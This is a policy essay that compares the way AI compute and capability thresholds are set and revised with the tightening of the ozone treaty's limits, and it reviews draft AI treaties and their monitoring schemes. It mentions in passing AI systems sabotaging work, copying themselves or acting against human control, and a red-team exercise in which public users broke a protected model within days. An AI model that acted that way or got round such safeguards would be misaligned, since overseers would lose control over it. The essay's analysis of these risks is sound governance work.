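California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have given a state agency a similar power to revise the figure of 10²⁶ from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller models could be just as dangerous. Under SB 53, the less strict law he signed in 2025, the technology department can only recommend new definitions, and its first recommendations are due by January 2027. The law's full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

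New York changed the threshold in its AI law before the law took effect. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments, which replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. A start-up that had raised billions and trained a very large model, but sold little, would have been covered by the original bill but is exempt from the main duties of the amended one.

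The federal government has removed its threshold. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and allowed the commerce secretary to update the figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day in office, which he could do alone because Biden had created the threshold without Congress.

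A fixed compute threshold can still change in effect. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they will grow tenfold, for example from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, in about twenty months, and the law will cover more models every year. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, since they let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute.

### Common models and reached thresholds

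There is a good case for raising some thresholds as models become common. Legislators chose compute thresholds to pick out the few most advanced models, because there had been no time to study their dangers. Once dozens of models have passed a threshold and years of use have revealed no serious harm, the duties it triggers cost developers money and take up regulators' time for little benefit. The EU's delegated power to change its threshold exists partly for this situation.

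The case for raising a capability level is weaker when the level describes the harm itself. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is still dangerous when ten others can do the same. Restricting it may achieve less, which is the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause on rivals, but the total danger has grown. Better defences would be a sounder reason for raising such a level. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped its researchers find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix. If defenders repaired software faster than attackers could exploit it, a given hacking ability would do less damage and the level could reasonably rise.

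Raising a threshold because a model has reached it is a different kind of change, although the new text may look the same. Two useful checks are whether the company's reason would have been just as good before any model came near the threshold, and whether the reason concerns the harm or the difficulty of complying. Anthropic's 2024 decision to downgrade its self-copying threshold does fairly well on both, since the company argued that it had overestimated the danger.

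Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder to judge. In 2025 the company split it into two levels, the lower being the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach that level but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult. Two weeks later the company's rewritten policy dropped the level, though a new category on sabotage by AI systems covers some of the same risk. Under the July 2026 wording, the threshold is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress.

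Progress counts as dramatic only if it is twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it saw before such help. Suppose the fastest earlier rate was a ninefold gain in a year, progress without AI would since have slowed to threefold, and AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, because a ninefold gain equals two years of threefold gains. But the threshold is an 81-fold gain, equal to two years of ninefold gains, so the company would not have crossed it.

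Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. It argues that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the existing trend may simply continue. This argument is about harm, but it assumes that the slowdown will last, and Anthropic adopted it when its models were already hard to clear under the older test. An outsider cannot tell from the published text whether the argument about harm or the difficulty of clearing the models mattered more.

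### Direction of each change

The table classifies a change as more cautious if it adds safeguards or covers more models, and as less cautious if it removes safeguards or covers fewer models.

| Threshold or rule | What happened | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interval between tests | Three months became six in 2024 | Away |
| Anthropic, self-copying models | Trigger for safeguards became a trigger for more tests in 2024 | Away |
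| Anthropic, AI research and state weapons programmes | New thresholds in 2024 and 2025 | Toward |
| Anthropic, theft by insiders | Left out of Level 3 security in 2025 | Away |
| Anthropic, pledge to pause | Replaced in 2026 by commitments that depend on rivals | Away |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Lower level dropped and upper level narrowed in 2026 | Away |
| OpenAI, persuasion | No longer tracked from 2025 | Away |
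| OpenAI, safeguards when a rival has none | May be lowered, on conditions, from 2025 | Away |
| OpenAI, monitoring and safety reviews | Stricter after the Hugging Face incident in 2026 | Toward |
| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation | New threshold in 2025 | Toward |
| Level 3 safeguards in 2025 and work on Astra in 2026 | Companies acted before they were sure a model had crossed the line | Toward, with no change to the threshold |
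| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Weeks of delay | Toward, but temporary |
| EU and California compute figures | Unchanged | Still |
| New York | Figure unchanged, fewer start-ups covered | Still on compute, away on coverage |
| US federal reporting rule | Revoked in 2025 | Away |

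## Whether AI thresholds could have the same features

No treaty limits how AI developers train their models, but researchers have drafted several. Some of the drafts include features that helped tighten the ozone limits. The table lists eight of these features with their closest AI counterparts.

| Feature of the ozone treaty | Closest AI counterpart | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity to count | Computing operations used in training | Yes, in European and American law |
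| A cut that happens unless the parties stop it | A compute limit that falls every year by default | No |
| Expert reviews followed by binding changes | Government tests that feed into a legal limit | The tests exist, but no binding international limit does |
| Substitutes | Narrower AI, or general AI with good evidence of safety | The first exists, the second does not |
| Few producers | A few chip makers and leading developers | Yes |
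| Trade bans on countries outside the treaty | Refusing to sell them AI chips | Only as national export controls |
| Payments | Shared access to AI, or compensation for chip owners | No international fund |
| Measuring the air | Satellite images, power records and inspections | Partly, without treaty inspections |

### Counting compute

The amount of computing used in training is the natural counterpart of tonnes of CFCs. Large training runs need specialised chips, electricity and time, all of which an inspector can measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would limit this computing. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that is far smarter than people at every mental task.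 They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². A developer with 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the higher one, so the rules would have little effect on hobbyists. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a facility open to inspectors.

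The proposed ban would apply at a threshold ten times lower than the one at which the European Union's extra duties begin. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the proposed threshold, and governments cannot recall the ones that anyone can download. The draft instead limits further training of older models to 10²³ operations. These models pose a problem similar to that of the CFCs left in old foam, except that the models don't decay and cost almost nothing to copy.

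*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals of this kind, which would start regulation at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. In the 1987 ozone talks, a freeze would have permitted twenty times as much use as a 95 per cent cut. Ozone scientists could also calculate how much chlorine each option would leave in the air. No similar calculation exists for how dangerous a model trained with a given amount of compute would be, which is why MIRI's researchers chose a low figure.

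### Why a fixed compute limit gets looser

A tonne of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987, but the same amount of computing produces a more capable AI model every year because developers keep finding better ways to train models. Scher and colleagues use a rate of threefold improvement a year, which means a developer needs a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

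Suppose a government caps training at 10²⁵ operations. After two years at that rate, a developer could stay under the cap and build a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations when the cap was set. To hold capability constant, the government would have to cut the limit to a ninth, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴. That would be equivalent only to a freeze under the ozone treaty, and reducing capability would require faster cuts.

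The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Their plausible range was five to fourteen months, or gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. They studied models from 2012 to 2023, so the current rate could lie outside the estimated range. The table shows what a limit of 10²⁵ would have to become to hold capability constant.

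| Efficiency gain per year | After two years | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10²³ | 6.8 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²¹ |

After five years the right limit could be 20 to 4,000 times lower than the original. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind most language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress.

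Repeated cuts would eventually reach equipment that ordinary businesses own. If gains were threefold each year, four years of cuts would lower the threshold for MIRI's ban from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²² operations, which the $500,000 cluster could perform in nine days. Further cuts would require governments to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

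They propose to stop the drift by banning research that makes general AI cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, and the United States and China would place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so keeping track of many of them may be feasible, but research ideas are easier to hide than data centres. The ozone treaty never needed such a ban, and it depended on chemists at private firms being free to look for better alternatives.

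A government could also keep the limit and change how it counts operations, as the Montreal Protocol's parties can do by revising a chemical's ozone-depleting potential. If methods became three times as efficient, each operation would count as three. Regulators would need to measure efficiency every year, but the companies with the best data have commercial reasons to keep it secret. Developers could also argue, perhaps correctly, that efficiency on ordinary language tasks is a poor guide to how easily a model acquires dangerous skills.

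### A cut that happens by default

The drift makes an automatic cut like the one in the 1987 ozone treaty look attractive. Governments could agree that a compute limit falls to a third of its previous level every January unless two-thirds of them vote otherwise. No AI law works this way. The EU's procedure for changing its threshold comes closest, but the Commission must first decide to act.

A preset schedule would probably be wrong because nobody knows the rate of progress well enough to set one. If governments planned for 5.3-fold gains a year and got 1.8-fold, the limit after three years would be about 25 times stricter than they intended. The opposite mistake would make it about 25 times too loose.

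The schedule would also be harder on companies than the CFC cuts were. A CFC maker could switch from selling one gas to another, but an AI developer whose limit fell exactly in step with efficiency gains could only keep making models as capable as its last one. Most of its investors are paying for better models, so the company would have a strong reason to seek the votes to cancel the next cut.

### Reviews that change the limit

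The ozone panels report at least every four years, and an adjustment takes a little over a year from proposal to binding rule. On that timetable, with threefold yearly gains, a new compute limit would be about three times looser when it took effect than when a government proposed it. Some proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review therefore call for yearly meetings, and one paper suggests revising thresholds every couple of months.

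Their own plan is a conditional treaty that would regulate training above a threshold and require a pause only if the risk is unacceptable. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models in Britain and several other countries, would set and revise the threshold and audit models during development. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, the government responsible would have to halt work on it. The ozone panels never had such power. Letting experts decide would save time, but governments may be less willing to be bound by the experts' decisions.

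The tests may also be too weak for this role. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably cannot help anyone make a weapon, but passing does not show that a model can. The treaty would require institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, yet it would order a pause only when they find the risk unacceptable. Many models could fall between the two, as Anthropic's did when the company could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Scholefield and colleagues also propose no voting rule for when institutes disagree, and China had no official national institute when they wrote.

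MIRI's draft has a faster procedure and more detail on who decides. A technical body would test the models that developers train within the limits and use the results to propose changes. Its head, the Director-General, could change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree.

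Suppose the technical body finds that developers can now do with 10²³ operations what used to take 10²⁴. The Director-General could lower the ban's threshold to 10²³ that day, but it would return to 10²⁴ a month later if either government refused to approve the change. Either of the two countries with the most to lose could therefore block an adjustment, which no single country can do under the ozone treaty. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement would work without both of them.

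Formally, raising a limit is no harder than lowering it. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from pressure to relax them, but the same requirement makes them just as hard to tighten. The emergency power is more likely to be used to tighten limits, because there will rarely be a security reason to raise one urgently.

Another clause favours loosening the limits. The Director-General may permit training above the ban threshold for safety tests, self-driving cars, medicine and anything else he or she considers safe. Such an exemption stands unless a council member vetoes it, whereas an emergency cut needs the council's approval to stay in force. An exemption could therefore remain after political support for it has faded, like the quarantine exemption for methyl bromide.

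### Substitutes and the companies that would sell them

People bought CFCs to keep food cold, and another gas could do that without damaging ozone. People who buy advanced AI want its general ability, which also makes it dangerous. Narrow systems can replace some of that ability for tasks such as diagnosing disease. MIRI's draft encourages these systems and lets companies keep running existing general models, but neither is much of a substitute for a customer who wants a system that can do most office work.

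A better substitute would be a general model with strong evidence of safety. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a research programme that aims to extract the procedures inside a model and prove mathematically that they obey safety rules. Many developers consider this impractical and rely more on testing, which has given mixed results. In one project, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system give harmful answers, and none got it to answer all ten test questions. When the system was opened to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

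Supporters of limits can answer that the CFC substitutes were not ready in 1987 either, and that firms developed them because the treaty would create a market for them. A firm that expected a ban on unsafe AI would have a similar reason to invest in safety. But chemists could measure how much ozone a new gas would destroy, so DuPont knew what it had to make. Researchers have no agreed test for the safety of a highly capable model, and a firm may not invest much in meeting an undefined standard.

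AI does depend on a few producers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on those processors, and two or three companies dominate the supply of memory for AI chips. The supply of chips is more concentrated than that of CFCs was.

These companies' interests are less favourable. DuPont could expect to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs, while a limit on training would reduce demand for chips without creating a new product to sell. MIRI's draft would let chip makers keep selling hardware for running approved models, but it would also let the council cap yearly output. Leading developers are closer to DuPont's position. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for common rules, but not for rules that would phase out their main product.

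### Chips as a trade lever

The chip trade rule in MIRI's draft resembles the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-parties. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to anyone outside the agreement, and would normally approve chip sales to one another. Exports of equipment would need the council's consent even among parties, because a chip is useful for a few years while a chip factory can keep producing for many more.

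Trade restrictions could be a stronger lever for AI than they were for ozone-depleting chemicals. Many countries could have built a CFC plant, but very few can build an advanced chip factory, so a country cut off from chip supplies would struggle to replace them. Scholefield and colleagues cite a study finding that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included means of enforcement. They also discuss a scheme in which an international body would certify countries that follow safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest.

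The countries that matter most are the hardest to pressure by restricting access to chips. The United States cannot be cut off from its own companies' chips. China has faced American export controls for years and is building its own supply chain. Further restrictions could persuade it to negotiate, or convince it that the controls are meant to hold it back and that it should finish its own factories sooner. Restrictions also become less effective as more countries learn to make chips and as developers need fewer of them.

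Trade rules would probably work better on middle-sized countries that want AI but cannot make the hardware. In the ozone talks, too, trade rules alone did not persuade the largest countries outside the treaty to join.

MIRI's draft goes much further than trade measures. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. If any country, inside or outside the agreement, seemed close to building superintelligence, others could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes. Scher and colleagues argue that deterrence has to be explicit because one violation could be fatal. Some governments would surely hesitate to sign a treaty that authorised attacks on their data centres.

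### Paying for restraint

Leading countries could share AI services with countries that agreed not to develop their own advanced models, much as the Multilateral Fund helps developing countries avoid controlled chemicals. Governments could also compensate the owners of chips that a treaty made less useful. MIRI's researchers suggest buying chips outright or offering cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored facilities.

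Buying the chips in a data centre with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, at $500,000 for every 16 chips. That is more than three times the largest three-year budget the Multilateral Fund has ever had. The cost would be lower if owners kept their chips and rented them out for approved work, as the draft allows.

The larger difficulty is deciding what the payment should cover. The extra costs that the Multilateral Fund pays can be calculated because both the old and new products exist. A country that gives up advanced AI loses the benefits of a system that nobody has built. Governments might value those benefits at anywhere from almost nothing to a large share of their country's future income.

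The direction of payment would also be different, because with AI the rich countries have the most to give up and no wealthier group exists to compensate them. Shared access might still keep a smaller country from hosting a company trying to avoid the rules. It could also appeal to leading countries that want more customers abroad.

### Checking without relying on reports

Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 because the gas spread through air that anyone could sample. A training run leaves no such trace. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power lines, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

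Larger sites are still easier to detect. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Their own figures show how much this uncertainty matters. If 16 chips reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in two years, 100 chips working equally efficiently would reach it in less than four months, and 1,000 in about 12 days. A government could therefore break the ban with a cluster that others might not find. The breach would be small compared with the compute leading developers have used, but it would become more dangerous as methods improved.

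For this reason the draft combines several kinds of evidence. Countries would trace chips from the factory, compare sales records with declared sites, and protect whistleblowers. At declared sites, inspectors could rerun a sample of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If they could not verify a site's work, its chips would have to be switched off.

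Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring that could withstand a government trying to cheat discreetly. They knew of no significant progress in the year or so after the estimate. Until such monitoring exists, inspectors would have to work on site, including in countries that regard their data centres as secret.

Scholefield and colleagues suggest easier first steps, such as requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing each one uses. This would help governments find private developers that break the rules, but it would not reveal a state's own project, because the state would control both the computers and the reports.

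### Military value, larger benefits and unseen harm

CFCs had modest military uses, but governments expect AI to matter greatly in war. A government may accept higher prices for refrigerators, but it will be more reluctant to let a rival get ahead in weapons or intelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

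Military value doesn't rule out a treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons underground, and in 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range arsenals and admit inspectors. Each feared the other's weapons more than it valued an advantage. But missiles are easier to count than chips and have few other uses, whereas a hospital and an army can use the same chip. MIRI's draft would allow lighter inspections at sensitive military sites. This might make the treaty acceptable to generals, but it would weaken inspections at the sites that would worry other governments most.

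The benefits at stake are also much larger. One extra percentage point of growth in the roughly $30 trillion US economy is worth about $300 billion in the first year alone. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is several times the $21 billion that the EPA expected the 1987 ozone cuts to cost the United States. Finke assumes that governments expect unrestricted AI to raise growth substantially and for a long time.

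The reply is that the possible harm is larger too. MIRI's researchers argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and most cost-benefit calculations would support one if that number were right. The main dispute is therefore about the probability. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions, whereas the ozone forecasts, despite their errors, were based on reaction rates that chemists had measured in a laboratory.

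Ozone loss was also visible before governments agreed to the first cuts. With AI, the harm that would justify the strictest limits has not happened. Scholefield and colleagues expect that people may respond only to concrete damage, so they want companies to report incidents. OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that a serious but limited incident can lead to tighter rules.

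However, incident counts are a poor measure of the larger danger. Finke cites a database with 370 AI incidents in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors. A year with few incidents would be weak evidence that a more capable model is safe, and someone who wanted to keep restrictions in place could cause incidents deliberately. MIRI's researchers object to waiting for warning incidents at all, because the first failure of a superintelligent system might leave nobody able to respond. That argument supports early limits, but governments would have to accept the costs before seeing the evidence that usually persuades them.

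### Limits that can only tighten

Some people who worry about AI want limits that governments can lower but never raise, and they have good reasons. Companies press hardest for relief when a limit starts to affect them, and most changes to AI developers' own safety policies since 2023 have made the policies less cautious. Firms would also have more reason to invest in safer products if they knew the limit could not rise. Setting a limit too low loses some growth, which may be recovered later, while setting it too high might allow permanent damage.

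The numbers are a weak basis for a permanent rule. Scher and colleagues call their thresholds guesses that need further study. A government might set a limit too low because the science was poor, or cut it too quickly because it overestimated efficiency gains. Under a one-way rule, a limit set 25 times too low would stay too low until efficiency gains made up the difference, which would take more than five years at 1.8-fold gains a year. Better defences might also make a once-dangerous ability harmless.

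Limits that can only be tightened could also weaken the first agreement, because negotiators would have a reason to demand high limits at the start. Others may refuse to sign. Finke argues that governments will change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, so they will want a way out of a treaty and are more likely to break one that doesn't provide it. He therefore gives a low rating on preserving national sovereignty to an agreement with no conditions for raising the limit, and warns that it might outlast the danger.

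The ozone treaty only partly supports either side. Its parties may loosen limits, and sometimes have, and they may leave the treaty. Yet none has left, and they tightened the CFC limits quickly. However, they had substitutes for CFCs and would have gained little by leaving, whereas a country that left an AI treaty could hope to gain a military or economic lead.

Finke proposes imposing a compute limit from the start and deciding later when to relax it. His model is the Vienna Convention, which put research before cuts, but he would reverse the order because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned. A new organisation would spend five years proposing the conditions for relaxing the limit. Those conditions would have to cover AI acting against human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society.

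If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events put its interests at risk. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long, so a signatory would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one.

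A fixed end date helps governments that are afraid of committing themselves forever, but Finke acknowledges that companies could plan larger projects for the day after and lobby against renewal. The limit would also loosen in the meantime. If efficiency tripled every year, a fixed compute limit would by the fifth year allow what had once taken 243 times as much compute, so the parties would need a separate way to lower it.

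The weakest part of the plan may be that the limit ends unless the parties agree to extend it, because a large country that wanted it to end could refuse. The Europeans and Japanese wanted a similar arrangement for the deeper CFC cut in 1987, but the negotiators chose the opposite. Under their approach, an AI limit would stay in force after five years unless a large majority voted to end it, and a smaller majority could lower it. A government could still get a mistake corrected, but it would have to persuade most of the others first.
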